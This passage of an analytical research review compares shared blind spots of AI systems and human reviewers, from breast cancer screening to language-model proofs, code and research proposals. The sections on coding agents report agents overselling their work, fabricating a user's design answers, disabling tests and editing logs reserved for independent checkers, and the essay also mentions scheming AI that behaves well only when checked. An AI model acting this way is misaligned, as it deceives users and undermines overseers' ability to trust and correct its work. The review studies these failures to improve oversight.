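| Top tenth of examinations | 5,546 | 692 | 11% |
| Other nine tenths | 431 | 1,120 | 72% |

The top tenth of AI scores included 93% of the cancers that radiologists had caught but only 38% of the interval cancers. If the AI's misses and the radiologists' misses were unrelated, these percentages would be about the same, and both would have missed roughly 360 of the same cancers, but they missed 1,120. If every interval cancer counts as an error, the AI and the radiologists clearly tended to miss the same cancers.

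The AI still adds something, since the tenth of examinations it scored highest contained nearly four times as many interval cancers as a random tenth would have. The top 3% of scores included 344 interval cancers, and both radiologists had given 226 of these their lowest suspicion rating. Finding them would take a lot of work, however. Excluding the cancers that radiologists had already caught, only about one in 75 examinations in that top 3% preceded an interval cancer.

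When radiologists miss most of the same cancers as the model, skipping the examinations it scores low loses few detections. If radiologists had not read the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations, they would have missed 107 of the cancers they caught, and the share of all cancers found at screening would have fallen only from 76.7% to 75.3%. But human review is a poor way to count the cancers in those examinations. There were 732, and two radiologists who read every image found just 15% of them. An operator who took 107 as the total would have underestimated the number of cancers almost sevenfold.

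*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports a nearly identical pattern for another AI system, which gave its highest score to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had caught and 40.0% of the interval cancers. However, a software update can change which cancers both the AI and the radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of one system on 200 interval cancers. The newer version raised 23 of them to the highest score and lowered 24 from it, so the total with that score fell by only one even though almost a quarter of the cancers gained or lost it. Both radiologists had read 20 of the 24 lowered cases as negative, so the update turned those 20 cancers, which the older version would have flagged, into shared misses.

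### Invisible cancers and overlooked ones

Many interval cancers weren't visible at screening, so missing them wasn't a reading error. A fast-growing tumour may not have existed yet, or may have been too small or too well hidden by dense tissue to show on the images. A low AI score and a normal reading are then both reasonable. These cancers increase the overlap between what the AI misses and what radiologists miss, even if the two share no blind spot.

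In the Norwegian data, low-scoring interval cancers appeared to grow faster than high-scoring ones. Of the invasive cancers with scores in the lowest 70%, 39% were of the most aggressive grade, compared with 25% of those in the top 3%.

Radiologists go back to the screening images to separate invisible cancers from overlooked ones. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists reviewed images from 119 Swiss interval cancers, mixed with 90 normal examinations, without being told where the cancers were. They found something worth investigating in 37 of the 119 and nothing in the other 82. An AI system gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 51% of the 37 but only 13% of the 82, so it also tended to miss the cancers that the radiologists couldn't see in hindsight.

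In 23 of the 37 cases, somebody had noticed a possible problem at the original screening. Radiologists discussed those cases in a meeting and sent 15 for further tests, which found no cancer. The mistake came later, in judging what the problem was.

*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) studied a type of X-ray that shows the breast in thin layers. Three radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers, knowing where each cancer had appeared but not how the AI had scored it. They counted a case as a clear miss if the cancer site showed an obvious abnormality. They used two other categories for faint or ambiguous signs, and a fourth for cases where nothing was visible.

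| AI score | Interval cancers | Nothing visible that called for a recall | Clear miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 19 | 12 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 17 | 4 | 7 |

At low scores, then, 63% of the cancers showed nothing and 5% were clear misses. At the highest score, 24% showed nothing and 41% were clear misses. (The paper's discussion gives the 24% as the share of clear misses, but its results show otherwise.)

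These reviews let us estimate how much of the coincidence in the Norwegian data would remain if the invisible cancers were excluded. The first row below repeats the Norwegian figures. The second keeps only the share of interval cancers that the Swiss radiologists could see in hindsight, calculated separately for high and low scores. The third does the same using the share that were clear misses in the tomosynthesis series.

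| What counts as a human miss | Missed in the AI's top tenth | Missed in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Every interval cancer | 11% | 72% |
| Cancers visible in hindsight | 7% | 34% |
| Clear misses only | 5% | 8% |

The estimates are rough because they combine three AI systems, two kinds of X-ray and slightly different cut-offs. A good part of the coincidence probably comes from cancers that nobody could have seen, but a substantial part seems to remain among cancers with at least some visible sign. There is too little evidence to tell whether any remains among obvious errors. The 8% depends on a single clear miss among 29 cancers, and without that miss it would be zero. Moshina and colleagues also illustrate a clear miss with a score of 8, which conflicts with their counts. Moving it to the middle row of their table would change the 5% and 8% to about 4% and 15%.

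Hindsight also makes cancers easier to see. Reviewers who know where a cancer is may recognise a faint shadow that no sensible radiologist would have acted on, since similar shadows appear in many healthy women. The Swiss review reduced this problem by hiding the location and including normal images, but its readers still knew they were taking part in a review of missed cancers.

Larger reviews of high-scoring cancers suggest that AI could help radiologists catch some of the visible ones. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) examined 429 Swedish interval cancers. According to the summary in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, 143 had the highest AI score, and 96 of those showed at least faint signs in hindsight. The AI had marked the right place in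 83, or 19% of all the interval cancers.

It is less clear whether AI can find cancers that people can't see at all. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, an AI system marked the correct place in 37 of 120 high-scoring interval cancers even though radiologists saw nothing there in hindsight. Moshina and colleagues, using a newer version of the same system on tomosynthesis images, found only one such case among 46. The AI may have marked some of the 37 correctly by chance. Each breast was imaged in two views, and the AI's correct marks appeared in both views 21% of the time when radiologists saw nothing or only non-specific signs, compared with 48% for more visible cancers.

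A second radiologist, or an AI system that points to the right part of the X-ray, can catch a cancer that the first radiologist overlooked. If the cancer doesn't show on the X-ray, rereading the image won't help, and the programme needs another source of evidence, such as an MRI scan, or a shorter gap between screenings.

### Different misses, and alerts that nobody acts on

When an AI system and a radiologist disagree, they tend to miss different kinds of cancer. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked 14 radiologists to review 26 cancers that either an AI system or at least one earlier reader had missed and the other had flagged. The 15 cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for the 11 that people missed. The researchers suggest that people more often overlooked the cancer,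 whereas the AI more often misjudged it, giving it a score below the threshold for recall, sometimes only slightly below.

The study can't show how often the AI and people miss the same cancers, because the researchers selected only cases where the two disagreed. Ten of the 11 cancers that people had missed came from one centre in Padua, so the difference in size may not hold elsewhere.

Complementary strengths help only if the radiologist acts on what the AI finds. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used images from 220 women who had 95 cancers between them. Four radiologists each served as second reader for every woman and could see the first reader's marks. The first reader was sometimes an AI system and sometimes one of five other radiologists, chosen at random.

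The second readers missed a cancer in 45 readings. In 32 of these, the first reader had missed it too. In the other 13, the first reader was the AI and had marked the cancer, but the second reader dismissed the mark.

Only some of the 32 cancers were missed by both an AI and a radiologist, because the first reader was human in about half of the readings. The paper doesn't give the split, but its other figures are enough to work it out. The final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. Given the total number of readings, those percentages fit 29 misses in the AI-first arm and 16 in the human-first arm. Subtracting the 13 dismissals from the 29 leaves 16 cancers missed by both readers in each arm, or about 8% of the cancers when the AI read first and 9% when a radiologist did.

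Replacing the first radiologist with an AI system hardly changed how often both readers missed a cancer, but it added cases in which the AI found the cancer and the radiologist overruled it. The radiologists had some reason to be sceptical, since 304 of the AI's 420 marks were false alarms. Because all four second readers saw the same 95 cancers, a few difficult ones could account for many of the misses.

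The same problem appears in routine practice. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) covers 24,427 screenings at Johns Hopkins, where radiologists could see the AI's marks as they read. The AI had marked 172 of the 187 cancers that the radiologists caught but only 3 of the 18 that they missed. In those three cases, the radiologists didn't call the women back for more tests despite the visible marks. The AI had given these three examinations only an intermediate score, which it also gave to about 35% of the examinations without cancer.

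The 172 and the 3 are a reason to discount estimates from old images, such as the 19% in Sweden, which assume that a correct mark would have led to a recall. They aren't a clean measure of coincidence, though, because the marks may have helped radiologists catch some of the 172.

The 18 missed cancers also show the weakness of using one score for a whole examination. The AI gave ten of them an intermediate or elevated score, but in seven of those ten it marked the wrong part of the breast. The Norwegian study of a million examinations didn't check locations, so some of the 38% of interval cancers that scored in its top tenth may have done so for unrelated reasons. Similarly, a language model could give a long report a low confidence score because of one harmless sentence, while assigning high confidence to the sentence that is wrong.

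### From mammograms to language models

The strong overlap in screening makes it more plausible that language models and their reviewers miss the same errors when neither sees the evidence needed to spot them. A contract extract without its definitions is like an X-ray on which the tumour doesn't show. The overlap is much weaker evidence about errors that are visible in the text, because the screening figures for clear misses are too uncertain to show that those misses overlap much.

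The biggest difference is that nobody trained these AI systems to win radiologists' approval. Eisemann and colleagues report that the system in the German study learned to classify images as normal, benign or malignant. An earlier version of that system preceded the one in the Norwegian study. The training labels came from radiologists' reports and annotations and from biopsies, and the developers used later screenings to confirm that normal images were normal. Radiologists' opinions therefore influenced the system, and a cancer that nobody reported could have entered the training data as normal. But training did not reward the system for making a wrong verdict look convincing.

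A radiologist also examines the X-ray itself, which the AI did not make. But a language model often writes the text that the reviewer judges, so preference training can shape what the reviewer sees. Because the overlap in screening arose without this pressure, we can't use it to estimate how much preference training adds to the overlap between a language model's confident errors and the errors that reviewers approve.

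Research reports may also lack the delayed check that breast cancer screening has. A tumour that everyone overlooks will often grow until it causes symptoms, and researchers can then use a registry to link it to the earlier images. But a wrong claim in a report may never cause a failure that anyone notices or traces back to it.

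## Long and open-ended work

A radiologist can read a mammogram in under a minute, and a mistake may later show up in a cancer registry. A research report, a proof written in prose or a large code change can take hours or days to check, and for some kinds of research even experts don't agree on the right answer. People will miss more errors when they can't check everything, but that doesn't show that they are especially likely to miss the errors on which the model was confident. There is little evidence on that question, because we know about most cases only because somebody caught the error, and few come with a record of the model's confidence.

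### One score for fifty steps

Suppose a report depends on 50 steps, each 99% likely to be right. If errors in different steps are unrelated, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. High confidence in each step would be justified, yet about two such reports in five would contain an error. For 95% of reports to be error-free, each step would have to be about 99.9% likely to be right.

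The 61% figure depends on how errors cluster. If one wrong assumption always made all 50 steps wrong, 99% of reports would be free of errors. If no report ever contained more than one error, only 50% would be. So even accurate scores for each step aren't enough to calculate the score for the whole report.

A single score also doesn't show where the problem is. Suppose 49 steps have a confidence of 99% and one has 50%. Averaging the logarithms, as researchers often do with token probabilities, gives about 97.7%, hardly lower than the 99% for a report without the doubtful step. Multiplying the confidences gives 31%, but a report with 120 steps at 99% each would get 30%, so a trigger based on the product would flag long reports even if no single step was doubtful. Agreement across samples helps little with proofs, because every attempt to prove a statement ends with that statement, whether or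 not the argument works.

Scoring each claim separately, as in *Think Through Uncertainty*, avoids the averaging. It can still miss an error in how the claims fit together, such as a term that changes meaning between page 2 and page 30.

Length affects reviewers too. If a report contains four errors and a reviewer has a 30% chance of missing each, the reviewer has a less than 1% chance of missing all four but a 76% chance of missing at least one. The chance of missing all of them matters for a proof, which a reviewer can reject after finding one fatal step. The chance of missing at least one matters for a report or code change that the reviewer corrects and passes on. Whether shared misses become more common in long work therefore depends partly on whether we count outputs in which every error goes unnoticed or outputs that still contain an error after review.

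Reviewers may also check differently when the text is dense. In *Plausibility as Failure*, people evaluated answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues, and well-written wrong answers passed as credible. A reviewer who reads this way could easily miss a contradiction between two distant passages, or assume an interpretation that removes it. But the evaluation method also changed between rounds, from rating scales to checklists, so denser tasks may not be the only cause.

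### Proofs that look right

In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five problems from their own field, combinatorial optimization. They meant the problems to be solvable by a strong student within a day. They gave GPT-5 a short description of each problem and one or two related papers, but not the answer they expected. It produced nearly correct proofs for three problems, including one that refuted the researchers' conjecture. The other two proofs were wrong but "initially appeared plausible and even convincing", and the researchers found the deep flaws only when they examined the details.

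On the last problem, Feldman and Karbasi came close to sharing a misconception with GPT-5. They had expected a particular algorithm to be easy to analyse, and GPT-5 proposed the same algorithm with a false proof. After working through the proof, they concluded that the idea might not be enough, and they no longer had a clear conjecture. A reviewer who checked only that GPT-5 had taken the expected approach would have approved the proof.

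Minor gaps make fatal ones harder to spot. In the first problem, GPT-5 used an inequality that holds only under a certain condition, which it neither stated nor checked. The proof was correct overall, so this gap did no harm. A reviewer who has filled several gaps like that may be less suspicious of the next one.

Feldman and Karbasi caught both false proofs, so neither was a shared miss. They had written the problems, knew the field and checked every proof in detail. The checking took so long that they tested only one model on five problems. The experiment doesn't show how often a busier expert would have approved the false proofs, or whether a confidence signal would have flagged them.

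GPT-5's success rate is also out of date. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* that AI systems have since helped to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture. To see how models handle less famous problems, they randomly sampled 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers. Three GPT models worked on them in turn, each attempting only those the previous ones had marked "unresolved". The models offered 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and left the other 75 conjectures marked "unresolved". That label serves as a crude confidence signal.

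A new instance of the same model then reviewed each solution, and 84% passed. GPT-6 Astra Pro, the strongest of the three, offered solutions to 17 conjectures that the other two had failed to solve, and its reviewing instance approved all 17. Astra may nearly always be right when it offers a solution, or a model may rarely find fault with its own arguments, as with the small model in Zhou's experiment. Only expert checking could settle this, and Jenne and colleagues left it to others.

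Some of the counterexamples had a different weakness. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single point. Objects like these can refute a conjecture as written without refuting the intended claim. A reviewer who checked only the logic would approve them, though the person who made the conjecture would probably object at once.

### Coding agents that oversell their work

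A coding agent may work for hours and then summarise what it did. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for overselling, meaning summaries and other messages that made the work seem more complete or better tested than the agent's own records supported. An AI judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 transcripts from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of real sessions from open-source developers, and rated 1.8% of all the transcripts as severe cases. In 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 5.7% and 0.1%.

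The 34.7% is the share of sessions in which the agent made at least one misleading claim, even if the claim was about a side issue or the agent corrected it later. It isn't the share that ended in faulty code. Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts, and a second model challenged only the verdicts of severe overselling. Most of the SWE-chat sessions used an older model, Opus 4.6. Transluce warns against comparing models, because developers used them for different tasks.

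In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user about design decisions, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each question and saved the choices in a file that other agents would treat as final. The user noticed because nobody had asked them anything, but someone who read only the file would have had no reason to doubt it.

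An agent that oversells its work states too much confidence, so a trigger that relied on the agent's own report would miss the problem. But by Transluce's definition, the agent already had the evidence for an accurate report, such as a failed test or an error message. A reviewer who read the log could often find that evidence, so many of these errors probably escape only the confidence signal and would be caught if a person looked. The study doesn't test this, because it didn't measure how often users noticed.

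Agents can also interfere with the checks, and a trigger is of little use if the agent can change the records the trigger relies on. The judge found that agents had weakened testing or review without permission in 14.7% of 4,990 SWE-chat sessions, and severely in 1.9%, although almost half of the severe cases came from one user. Some agents disabled tests, and others wrote entries in logs that only independent agents were supposed to edit.

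Overselling may well be more common when work is hard to check. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes using agents for very difficult tasks and long, unsupervised projects, and thinks this probably makes overselling both more frequent and more visible. This is one experienced user's impression, based only on the overselling Greenblatt noticed.

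### When experts supply the answers

For some work, the only available standard is expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other, and that researcher's preference counts as the correct answer.

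The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the label on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The remaining models did no better than guessing, and the lowest score was about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so Fable 5's lead could be due to chance and the scores below 50% mean little. Some proposals also appear in as many as ten pairs, which makes the results noisier.

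The models may have had a harder task than the researchers. Opus 4.6 had already filtered the proposals over several rounds, keeping those it rated highest, so the remaining ones may differ mainly in ways such models don't detect. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. On 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points.

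Even the researchers often disagreed. Before Baig and colleagues filtered the judgments, two researchers who compared proposals for the same question agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% where the first researcher was strongly confident, but stayed near or below 50% elsewhere. About 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, which more careful reading could fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and may need an experiment to resolve. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which a commenter on an online post about *TASTE* thought was too little for a considered opinion.

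The 77% measures agreement rather than correctness. As with the French essay grades, a mistake that all ten researchers shared would count as the right answer, and a model that avoided it would lose the point. Baig and colleagues suggest using the test to evaluate ways of training models to judge research. A higher score would show that a model was a better substitute for these researchers, but the model could also share their mistakes.

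### Judging the process as well as the result

Joe Carlsmith (2025) considers how people could still evaluate such work in the fifth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. For example, a reader of a physics textbook can check its derivations, and can also ask who wrote it and how reliable their other work has been.

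How well people can judge work from its output alone depends on the field. Some tasks have a numerical score. In ordinary science, people can test a claim by experiment or check the mathematics. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall strategy for AI safety, people can only think about the claim and argue. Disagreements there tend to last, and Carlsmith is most worried about evaluating AI work of this kind. The low agreement in TASTE suggests that the worry extends to empirical research, at least when researchers judge a proposal before anyone runs the experiment.

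AI systems could help people judge outputs, for example by breaking a large question into smaller ones. Carlsmith doubts this always works, since a huge team of untrained workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, however finely someone divided the task.

To judge the process, researchers study how a system behaves on tasks where people can check the results, and ask whether it will behave the same way where they can't. They can also examine the model's internal workings. A reviewer often has good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer. Carlsmith points out that similar evidence may be harder to get for an AI, which makes checking the output more important.

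For shared misses, this approach would mean measuring how often errors escape both the confidence signal and the reviewers on long tasks with known answers, then applying that rate to tasks without known answers. The second step is weak because tasks with known answers are usually ones that someone can check, which may make their errors easier to notice. A scheming AI, meaning one that secretly seeks power, could also behave well only when people were able to check it. Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic, and proposes automating the empirical research first, then using it to test and improve methods for evaluating the conceptual work.

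One experiment suggests that changing the process can prevent many errors. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had the same model carry out social science research in two ways. In the first, AI agents did everything, including writing the statistical code. In the second, fixed code handled the data and the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the argument for drawing causal conclusions, and publication. Three experts found critical failures in 72 of 100 runs of the first kind and 16 of 100 of the second.

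Some of the difference may come from people withholding flawed papers instead of improving them, because when a person withheld a paper, the experts judged that decision. The improvement was also smallest for causal arguments, where judgment mattered most. The share of runs with a credible causal argument rose from 31% to 65%, while the share whose text matched their results rose from 29% to 78%. These figures, too, use the experts' verdicts as the standard.

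### Checks that don't rely on a reader

The strongest reason for optimism is that some checks don't depend on whether an argument sounds convincing. A computer program checks a formal proof and accepts it only if every step is valid, so small risks of error don't add up as they do in a 50-step report. *OEIS Open* (2026) gave AI models 492 open conjectures stated in formal terms, and they resolved 147 at a cost of $50 per conjecture. The paper projects that the best current models would resolve about 216 at $200 each.

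People still need to check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Software had translated these conjectures into formal language, and a translation error could lead to a valid proof of the wrong claim. The trivial group and the one-point graph show how a model can settle a statement without answering the intended question. Still, comparing one statement with its formal version is usually far less work than checking a long proof.

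Rerunning an experiment or test can expose errors that no reader could see. Chandna and colleagues had to rerun Wen and colleagues' reading experiment to discover that its reward model never saw the stories. A user can check an agent's claim that all tests pass by running them. But the same faulty code will usually give the same faulty result, so the rerun has to vary something or lead someone to inspect the code.

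Expert reviewers sometimes reject work that has passed an automatic check. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of software projects reviewed AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, and would have rejected many of them. METR cautions that the models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. A maintainer may also reject working code because it is hard to maintain.

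Formal proof and reruns help least with the kind of judgment that worries Bowkis and colleagues. A claim that an experiment on a small model predicts the behaviour of a much larger one usually has no formal statement to verify, and nobody can test it directly until the larger model exists.
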